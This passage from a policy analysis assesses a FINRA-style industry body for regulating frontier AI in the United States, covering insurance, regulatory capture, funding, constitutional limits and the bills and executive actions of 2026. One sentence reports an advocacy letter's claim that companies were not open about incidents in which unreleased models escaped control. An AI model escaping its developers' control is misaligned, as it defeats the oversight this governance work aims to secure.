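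### Insurers as enforcers

Some advocates of lighter regulation would leave part of this work to insurers. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. Nuclear plants with worse ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) pay more for insurance, but this works only because INPO does the inspecting and the insurer covers a limited loss, the plant itself.

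Liability to the public is much harder to insure. Thomas notes that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single airliner may carry between $750 million and $2 billion. Reactor owners fund the next layer themselves, although Thomas describes it as government insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each owner must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor after a serious accident anywhere in the United States. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Claims from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan have been several times larger.

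Cyber insurance is closer to AI, and its record is mixed. Thomas reports that insurers struggled for decades because data on attacks was secret and quickly went out of date. In the past several years they have reduced their customers' risk, mostly by requiring old precautions such as prompt software updates and two-step login. These requirements help correct the worst practices but do little to identify the best ones, which an AI rule needs to do. Insurers have also limited their cover for the largest losses. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

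AI insurance seems to be developing in the same way. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by Lloyd's insurers, for losses caused by chatbot errors. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits against its own standard. These insurers could be useful for ordinary failures, which happen often enough to price. But the Insurance Services Office, which supplies standard policy wording to much of the American industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims more broadly.

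Even if insurance against a catastrophe were available, a developer would have little reason to buy enough of it. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court might award. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, so an insurer would have to charge at least that much for full cover to avoid losing money on average. Without insurance, the developer could lose at most its own $500 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million a year. Full insurance would cost it at least ten times as much as the loss it avoids.

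The same gap gives the company less reason to invest in safety. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would save the public $2.5 billion a year but save the company only $250 million. Managers who cared only about profit would turn it down. Larger fines or damages would not change their minds, because the company would already lose everything it has in the worst case.

Congress could make insurance compulsory, as most states do for drivers, but an insurer can also lack the money to pay damages. All the property and casualty insurers in the United States together have roughly $1 trillion in capital, a fifth of the damage in the example, and they also need it to cover other claims, such as those from hurricanes and car crashes.

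A better idea is to penalize companies financially for dangerous conduct while they can still pay. Some legal scholars favor punitive damages for near misses. Thomas objects that courts or legislatures would have to define a near miss and could not keep up with the technology. But the virus rule would supply much of the definition, because leaving a jailbreak open for two days is a breach whether or not anyone makes a virus.

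The nuclear industry's shared fund may also be worth copying. If each of five developers had to pay up to $20 billion after a catastrophe caused by any of them, the fund would hold at most $100 billion, or 2 percent of the damage in the example, so it would compensate few of the victims. But each company could lose up to $20 billion because of another's poor safeguards, so it would have a strong reason to tell the examiners if it heard that a competitor was ignoring jailbreaks.

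## How capture happens and what limits it

Good enforcement cannot make up for a weak rule. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to favor the interests of the industry it regulates over the public's. Co-regulation is more open to capture than direct regulation because companies fund the industry body, lend it engineers, sit on its board and supply much of its information.

### What counts as capture

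The economist George Stigler started the modern debate with *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each company it protects but cost each customer only a few dollars, so only the companies lobby. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that decided which airlines could fly between American cities. It had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

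*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews from early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and policy specialists, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, as would happen if AI followed Stigler's pattern and the leading developers sought strict rules that start-ups could not afford. Thomas also thinks compliance costs would keep few rivals out.

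A weak rule does not prove capture, because regulators also make honest mistakes. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, says anyone who alleges capture should show three things: what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and took action that could plausibly have caused it.

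Suppose the virus rule's deadline for fixing jailbreaks grew from 24 hours to a week during drafting. If the file contains test results showing that hurried fixes create new vulnerabilities, the longer deadline may be better for the public. If the file shows only that three members lobbied for the longer deadline to save money on weekend staff, and the board agreed, the change meets all three parts of the test for capture.

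Most evidence about AI companies shows only that they tried to influence policy. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied news coverage of large AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and likened the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can rarely show that the policy would otherwise have been better. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence it had.

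### Money, jobs, information and outlook

Companies can influence a regulator most directly by paying for it. The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator says the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators is the credit-rating business. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, the difference disappeared.

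By the 2000s, banks could take a package of mortgages to whichever agency offered the best rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Nearly everyone had misjudged house prices, so the banks' payments to the agencies cannot explain all of the downgrades. But an agency that looked harder for its mistakes would have lost customers. An AI tester would lose customers for the same reason if developers could hire and replace it.

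Companies can also offer regulators their next job. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of SEC lawyers by deHaan and colleagues found that those who left for private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because winning them showed their skills. So the movement of staff is not by itself a sign of capture. Wei and colleagues' interviewees on AI mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some European rules. Thomas's plan to pay market salaries would make the industry body's permanent staff less eager to leave, but engineers on loan already have a job waiting at a developer.

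Control of information seems to be the most common route to capture in AI. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Experts in nine described companies managing what officials know, for example by disclosing less about a new model than about earlier ones. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The committee drafting the virus rule could easily spend weeks on whether to require 3,000 tests or 4,750 and never ask whether ordinary users need detailed virology answers.

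Officials may also come to see the industry as it sees itself, even if nobody offers them anything. Seven interviewees mentioned the status of AI executives and experts, and one described politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". A better-documented case comes from banking. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia business professor, why its supervisors had failed to foresee the financial crisis. He found that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Many supervisors worked inside the banks they examined. AI examiners would work inside developers in the same way under continuous inspection, which is a good reason to move them between developers every year or two.

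| Route | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|
| Money | Testers that pass more models get more work, or the body's budget falls after a tough decision |
| Movement of staff | Examiners found fewer faults at the companies that later hired them |
| Information | The body relies on developers' figures without repeating the tests, and learns of incidents from the press |
| Shared outlook | Public governors almost never vote against industry, and outside comments almost never change a draft |

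Each of these may have an innocent explanation. For example, a public governor may vote with industry because industry is right. All of these are still worth publishing every year, because a pattern would help the supervisor decide where to look.

### The missing eighths

Nasdaq dealers used to quote share prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they studied, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. The gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back lost at least $250 instead of $125.

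The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, both regulated the dealers and owned the market they traded in. Stoltmann and Edwards write in *FINRA Governance Review* that the NASD had known the facts for a substantial time and done nothing to protect the public. In August 1996 the SEC found that dealers had exercised undue influence over the NASD's regulatory work. Its order imposed 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in the NASD's governance and an independent internal audit, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

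This case comes unusually close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's full test. The SEC could gather that much evidence because it had the power to demand dealers' records, but it started looking only after two outsiders had studied the prices. AI has no public price record, so an industry body would have to create something similar by publishing how many tests each developer ran, how many failures it found and how each draft rule changed before it reached the board.

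### Twelve public votes and ten industry votes

The main reform after the scandal was to give outsiders more votes. Under FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, public governors must outnumber industry governors. In July 2026, Thomas counted 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, with the chief executive holding the 23rd seat. If everyone votes, a majority is 12, so industry governors who vote together need only two public governors to join them.

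Absences can make it even easier for industry to win a vote. FINRA's *Meetings of Board; Quorum; Required Vote* bars proxy voting and lets a majority at a meeting decide for the whole board, provided that more than half of the board and at least half of the public governors take part. If all ten industry governors attend and four of the other 13 members do not, industry can win 10 to 9 without any public governor's vote.

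By August, FINRA listed only 11 public seats. On November 2 it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two.

| Board | Industry | Public | Chief executive | Other votes industry needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's count, July 2026 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| FINRA's website, August 2026 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest board under the proposal | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
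| Largest board under the proposal | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

FINRA argues that the reason for the old rule no longer applies because the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006. It also says that professional staff control enforcement decisions and that the audit committee would keep its public majority. The sale ended one serious conflict of interest, but brokers still gain from lenient rules whoever owns the market. If the SEC agrees, a safeguard adopted after a proven scandal will have lasted about thirty years. Congress could prevent the same change at an AI body by writing the ratio into the statute.

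Who counts as "public" also matters more than the ratio. A public governor must have no "material business relationship" with a broker, but according to Stoltmann and Edwards, FINRA's by-laws do not define the phrase. They give the example of William Heyman. The NASD first seated him as an industry governor, called him "non-industry" in 2005 and made him a public governor in 2006, although he worked for the insurer Travelers throughout. He later chaired FINRA's board. Stoltmann was not a neutral observer, because he led an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, but the changes in Heyman's label are still hard to defend.

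FINRA's 11 public governors in August included a former finance chief of one brokerage, a retired technology chief of another, and two former heads of the SEC division that oversees trading. Nothing suggests that the two former executives vote as a bloc with industry, and a board needs some people who know the business. But their two votes are all that industry would need. An AI body could reduce this risk by barring anyone who had worked for a developer, or held shares in one, within the previous five years, though it would lose some good candidates.

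### What critics say about FINRA's enforcement

The board's membership matters only if it affects what FINRA does. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several complaints about FINRA's enforcement. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted". It labeled none in the first year it had this power, though SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases and had only public records, so FINRA may have known something SLCG did not. Even so, labeling no firms in a year seems lenient.

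The best-known academic study, by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019), used FINRA's public database. About 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Many who lost their jobs for misconduct found another in the industry within a year. This record looks lenient, but the study does not show that a government agency would have been stricter with the same advisers.

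Brokers also complain about FINRA. At a House hearing in March 2026, an investor advocate called its rulebook overhaul a "path towards securities industry appeasement", while a bond dealers' group doubted that the overhaul would produce real rule changes (Waddell, 2026, *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*). FINRA is probably not just doing what its members want if both sides are unhappy with it, though that doesn't mean it has the balance right.

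The SEC was meant to catch such problems. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance. The SEC checked whether the board had the right mix of seats, but not whether its members had conflicts of interest. An AI supervisor should review such conflicts every year, starting with the public governors.

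### A dozen members or three thousand

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) counted 156 large member firms and 2,847 small ones, which have no more than 150 registered brokers each.

Small brokers and Wall Street banks often want different rules, which makes it hard for FINRA's members to push it in one direction. An AI body might have twelve members, whose chief executives could agree on a position in one call. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organize more easily than large ones because each member gets a bigger share of whatever the group wins. If the twelve members paid equal fees, each would supply about 8 percent of the budget, compared with an average of 0.03 percent for a FINRA member.

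They might not even be twelve separate interests. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and Thomas warns of voting blocs among companies that own parts of one another. The stakes are also higher, because a decision to expel a developer or block a model could, as the Cato Institute points out, determine whether the company has a product to sell. Even the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, which supports the FINRA model, concedes that having only a handful of members makes capture an especially important question.

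Thomas replies that a small number of firms is easier to watch than a large one. SEC commissioners struggle to follow rule changes from many organizations, and a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. With a dozen developers, the supervisor, the press and the public could pay close attention to each.

That is a good argument about compliance, but Madoff is a poor example. He had chaired Nasdaq and was one of the best-known people in the business. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about him between 1992 and 2008 and had failed to investigate them competently. Close attention to the companies also does not stop them from publicly agreeing on a weak rule. Rivalry may do more to prevent that, since several AI chief executives openly dislike one another, but it will not help when a rule burdens them all equally.

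### Paying for the body

Thomas would fund the industry body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would then also cover foreign and open-weight models running on American computers, and no developer could threaten to withhold its fees. If those companies sold $500 billion of computing a year, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $500 million. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum rate. The minimum matters because the body would propose its own budget, and a board friendly to industry might prefer a small one.

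The levy would not completely separate the payers from the regulated companies, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop models. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes keeping all industry money out of defining "safe", but it is not obvious who else would pay. Congress could fund the work, but it can cut an appropriation whenever a company complains. Private donors could too, but many of the large ones interested in AI made their money in technology.

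Accounting offers a precedent. The boards that write accounting standards used to depend on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms. In 2001 Enron considered pledging $500,000 to the international board, and its auditor asked in an email whether the money would bring access to the people in charge. After Enron collapsed, Congress replaced contributions to the American board with a compulsory fee on listed companies, so the money still came from industry but no company could offer or withhold it.

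The fee did not protect the board from politicians. In March 2009, members of Congress threatened to act if the board did not relax its rules on valuing banks' troubled assets, and it relaxed them three weeks later. An AI levy would have the same limit, because it would remove one means of pressure on the industry body but companies could still use lobbyists.

### Dissenters, whistleblowers and outside groups

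Independent governors need to be independent of the people who choose them. Under Thomas's plan, a candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. He expects this to select people the industry respects, but it would also let the industry governors veto anyone they fear. When FINRA was forming in 2007, the Massachusetts Securities Division objected to letting the industry choose investors' representatives, even indirectly, and wanted investor groups to help select them. An AI statute could likewise let public-health and consumer organizations fill some seats without the industry's consent.

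Governors who lose a vote should be able to publish their reasons. In 2014 Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, dissented when the agency let the Royal Bank of Scotland keep a privilege in selling securities after a subsidiary had pleaded guilty to rigging interest rates. Members of Congress then began to question such waivers, which had attracted little notice before. On an AI board, a dissent would also force the two public governors who had sided with industry to explain themselves. Dissenters would have to send any part of their reasons that described how to make a virus to the supervisor in confidence.

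Staff often see a problem before the board does, but the wording of whistleblower laws can leave them unprotected. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the New York Fed, concluded in 2012 that Goldman Sachs had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding and then fired her over it. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason. A court dismissed her lawsuit because the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was not a law or regulation. In AI, the most important warning might be that a proposed pass mark is too low, which breaks no law either. The statute should protect staff who report a weak rule or pressure to soften a finding, as well as those who report a breach.

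In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite worried that the friendly, repeated dealings that make persuasion work also make capture easy. They proposed giving public-interest groups access to all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to take a company to court. Other groups could compete for the seat, so a group that grew too close to industry might lose it.

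Secrecy makes this difficult for AI. A consumer group cannot see the secret test prompts for the virus rule, but it could appoint a virologist with a security clearance, paid from the levy. Choosing the group is also hard, because advocates can be captured too. Companies have funded both sides of the debate over regulation because of AI's potential dangers, according to a newsletter article by cainhillier in *Capitol Hill Climbing*. Groups that want the seat should have to disclose their donors. A right to sue could also cause long delays, so it might be better to let the group demand a written answer from the supervisor and go to court only if it gets none.

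Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, asks for simpler protections in Google's version of the industry body: a public-interest majority on the board, published audit summaries, and limits on officials moving to the companies they oversee. Google proposes a board with a mix of independent and industry members. Gondwe also objects that Google wants the body to weigh safety against "speed to market", because that would let companies present any delay as a threat to the country.

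### The letter to the Senate

Some groups think no set of safeguards is enough. On September 16, 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking that any law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. The groups also wanted mandatory independent audits, testing before both internal and public use, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

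The letter bases its case on claims that companies have released products that endangered users and have not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. This is a strong argument against letting companies judge their own safety, but it applies less clearly when a government supervisor must approve every rule and can replace a bad one. Even then, the company that writes the first draft sets the agenda. If the supervisor usually approved what it received, companies would in practice set the rules.

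Defenders of the FINRA model answer that industries capture direct regulators too. Stigler's airline board was a government agency, and so was the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. The Interior Department's inspector general found that staff in the Service's Louisiana office had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. One employee inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job there. The FAA depended on Boeing's employees for much of what it knew about the 737 MAX. Thomas adds that technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an industry body would at least move some of that influence into a formal process with public comment.

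Federal agencies can also be captured, but companies have more direct influence over an industry body. A company that wants to weaken an agency's rule has to persuade officials from outside, whereas in an industry body it has a vote on the board and an engineer on the committee. Federal agencies also have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, while FINRA does not. Congress could extend that duty to an AI industry body, with exceptions for trade secrets and weapons data, so that outsiders could look for signs of misconduct like the missing odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq.

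## Setting up the body in law

Only Congress can create many parts of the design, including a freedom-of-information duty. A president can tell federal agencies to test models and publish advice, but needs a statute to make a company join a private body and obey its rules. The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give such a body. By December 2026, the leading bills had moved towards direct regulation.

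### What needs a statute

Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy points out in the Washington Examiner that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983. Before then, a broker could stay outside the securities dealers' association and answer directly to the SEC, so Braithwaite could compare inspection rates for members and non-members.

An AI law could start by giving each developer the same choice between joining the industry body and accepting direct supervision under rules at least as strict. A company could then decline to join a private organization without escaping regulation. The supervisor would need staff to write rules for the companies that stay out, but it would need many of the same people anyway to write backstop rules.

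Binding rules need a statute that specifies the goal, the subjects the rules may cover and who approves them. The strict default also needs a statute, because it would stop a company from selling a product until the supervisor had checked its proposal. A compulsory levy on computing power needs one too.

Only Congress can give the industry body lasting protection from antitrust suits. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed a step in that direction, an amendment on collaboration against AI security risks that would be added to the annual defense bill. The amendment's text, printed in the Congressional Record, takes its definition of the antitrust laws from a 2015 cybersecurity law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking those laws. Sharing a newly found jailbreak is fairly similar, but agreeing to keep a model off the market until it passes a test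 goes much further.

Penalties also need a statute, and the courts may slow them down. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury to win civil penalties for securities fraud. A developer facing a large fine would probably demand a jury as well, and the case could last for years. Orders that restrict a model are legally safer, because they are meant to prevent harm and judges have long issued such orders without juries. The supervisor should therefore not have to rely on fines when it needs a quick result.

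### What could start without one

The federal government could begin by having its agencies buy models only from developers that follow the industry body's rules. A company that lied about its compliance to win a contract could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, so a promise to follow the rules would have more force than the accord that six companies signed in September.

The government has limited power over developers as a customer. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies access to their models for $1, so neither was depending on that revenue. Defense contracts are worth more, but a developer could still decide to lose them in order to release a model to the public early.

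The president's power to attach conditions to contracts is also limited. Several courts blocked President Biden's 2021 order that contractors' employees be vaccinated against Covid-19, finding that it went beyond the president's power over purchasing. A safety test for the model an agency is buying is much more closely related to the purchase than a vaccine requirement was. A rule about models that a developer uses only internally would be easier to challenge than such a test.

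Thomas suggests a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would deal with the antitrust problem. The government must first find a threat to national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to cover critical infrastructure. Officials then call the companies together, run the meetings and keep a transcript. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. A company that follows the finished agreement has a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency made such an agreement in 2020 so that competing suppliers could coordinate deliveries of masks and other medical goods.

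Five developers could use a voluntary agreement to adopt the virus rule's common test and promise not to release a model that failed it. That would be a real improvement on the Frontier Model Forum. But no developer would have to sign, and a signatory could withdraw when the test became inconvenient.

Hoefer would start with voluntary membership, set up the testing system, and make membership compulsory later if Congress saw the need. But that step can take a long time, as it did for the electricity grid, whose standards stayed voluntary for 37 years. A temporary agreement should at least have an end date and a public record of which companies failed to follow it, so that Congress has evidence when it writes the law.

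### Coal prices, racehorses and stockbrokers

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot let a private body make law unless a government agency really controls it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Congress then passed another law, under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). An AI law in which industry proposes rules and a supervisor makes the final decision would follow the second model.

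Lawsuits over horse racing have tested how much control government must keep over a private body that drafts rules. In 2020 Congress assigned a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to draft national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute and could not change the wording. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this made the private body the real lawmaker. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules, and the Fifth Circuit then accepted the rule-writing part of the system.

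In 2024 the same court rejected the enforcement part, objecting that the Authority could investigate people, charge them and impose penalties before the FTC reviewed anything. Two other appeals courts disagreed, reasoning that the FTC's power to write rules for the Authority and review its decisions was enough.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company calculates how much money a federal telephone-subsidy fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses its figures to set a charge on telephone companies. The Court reasoned that the company only advises the commission, which makes the decision. It then sent the horse-racing cases back to the appeals courts to reconsider. Under the telephone rules, the company's projections count as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days. Courts might therefore let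 an AI rule take effect because its supervisor missed a deadline, so Congress would have to forbid that itself.

FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast procedure after accusing it of breaking a cease-and-desist order thousands of times. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC looked at the merits. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that expelling the firm without that review was probably unconstitutional. FINRA changed its rules, Hoefer reports, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge.

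These cases suggest that an AI law must give the supervisor the power to rewrite proposed rules and require it to review serious sanctions before they take effect. In the virus example, the industry body's examiners could prepare the order to switch off the biology answers, but an official at the supervisor should sign it. If an official is always on call, that might take an hour.

The Cato Institute doubts that this kind of repair can work for long, because each added review makes the body slower. Cato would leave research, testing and technical standards to private bodies, and have a federal agency either make or promptly review any decision that compels disclosure, punishes a developer or blocks a model. That division adds little delay for AI, because coercive decisions about a dozen companies will be rare. The delays that threaten the design come mostly from drafting and approving rules.

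### Who appoints the governors

A more basic objection, from the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, is that FINRA is unconstitutional and a copy of it for AI would be too (Morgan, 2026, *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*). The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires officials who wield significant federal power to be appointed by the president with the Senate's consent or, in some cases, by the president alone, a court or the head of a department. FINRA enforces federal law, writes regulations and examines companies, yet nobody on its staff was appointed in any of these ways. The foundation is making this argument in a pending case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

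FINRA usually argues that its staff are private employees and so need no such appointment. That argument would be weaker for a body that Congress created specifically to regulate AI and that every developer had to join. A cautious Congress would plan for the possibility that Morgan is right.

One solution is to let the Commerce Secretary appoint and dismiss the body's governors. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) suggests this would work. The case concerned a panel of 16 volunteer medical experts who decide which preventive treatments most health insurers must cover without charge. The Supreme Court upheld the panel because the health secretary appoints its members, can dismiss them at will and can block their recommendations before they become binding. Outside experts can therefore write rules with legal force if a politically accountable official supervises them.

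The drawback is political control. Less than two weeks after the ruling, the health secretary postponed the panel's next meeting. Thomas wants a private board largely because a president cannot dismiss its members, and Morgan objects to that protection. If the government appointed a permanent majority of the board, courts would also probably treat the body as part of government. Developers would then have constitutional rights against it. That would answer Morgan's complaint that FINRA denies brokers the full protection of the Bill of Rights, but the body would keep few features of a private organization.

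The other solution is to keep the private board but give it less power. The board would propose rules and penalties, and the supervisor would adopt each one in its own name. Hoefer calls this "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". It is probably the better choice for AI, because industry's knowledge would still inform the drafting, and no private person would hold a power that the Constitution might reserve to officials. The supervisor's approval would also be harder to treat as a formality, since an official would have to put their name to every rule.

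That official will not be independent of the president. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without claiming she had done anything wrong. The resulting case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, called into question a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect such commissioners from dismissal, and Thomas's July article treats the president's power to dismiss them as settled. That power makes a supervisor's control over a private body easier to defend in court, because the supervisor answers to an elected president. It also lets a president who wants a model released dismiss an official who objects.

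Congress can still make such interference visible by requiring written reasons for every approval and letting outside groups challenge approvals that ignored the test results. The strict default would also help, because it keeps a model off the market until someone approves the developer's proposal. A president who dismissed the supervisor would still have to find another official willing to sign the approval.

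### From the June order to the November elections

The US government spent most of 2026 restricting AI models without a law written for the purpose. An executive order at the start of June set up voluntary reviews. Within weeks the government went much further. It imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claims Journal reported. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. On July 8 the administration gave it a "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. Both companies called the government's moves excessive.

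In August, senators asked the administration which laws supported the restrictions, which agencies made the decisions, and whether officials would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls the result "ad hoc governance" and notes that CAISI has a budget of $15 million. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million for a top engineer, the whole budget would pay for 15 engineers, leaving nothing for computers.

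The Treasury's FINRA-style plan of July was partly meant to give companies more certainty, but the draft order to carry it out stalled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in September on a Senate bill between John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would have required developers to design models to prevent catastrophic risks and allowed the government to block some releases, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

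Trump publicly rejected the idea of an AI agency and said the government would watch the industry "closely through the Department of Justice". At the end of the month he signed the accord with the six companies. Early in October the White House set up its AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with a 120-day deadline that falls in early 2027. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported that the task force was concentrating on using existing law.

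Clayton oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC. In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Vinh Nguyen predicts that Clayton will tacitly allow the companies to form a self-regulatory organization, then consider whether it needs legal backing. Nguyen would add hospitals, banks and public-interest groups as members, and let them complain to a government overseer when the developers ignored their advice. That would improve the body, but without a statute the overseer could not make the developers heed the advice.

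Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will control them from January. Maria Cantwell, who may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that under the plan NIST would set safety standards, and government and outside testers would examine models continuously. Any bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

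### Three bills without an industry body

The three leading bills would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, Hashim and colleagues report. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the text of their SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases on Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act in November.

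| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety rules | Developers, in their frameworks; no binding federal safety standards | Government | Government, through a licensing system |
| Who tests models | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Private verifiers |
| How government can block a model | By an order against a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary can stop a release | By withholding the approval that every release needs |

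The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with fresh findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model for that kind of risk in any other way, so they could not repeat June's improvised controls on those grounds.

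Breaking such an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. In the virus example, the company earned that much by leaving the answers on, so the fine alone would deter it only if it was certain to get caught. The July version also made willful violations a crime, which managers would probably take more seriously than a fine.

An agency with the power to block also needs the expertise to judge when to use it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post about the July version, predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office". The SAFE draft is weak in a different way, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. On the illustrative calendar, models would pass three milestones before the standards applied.

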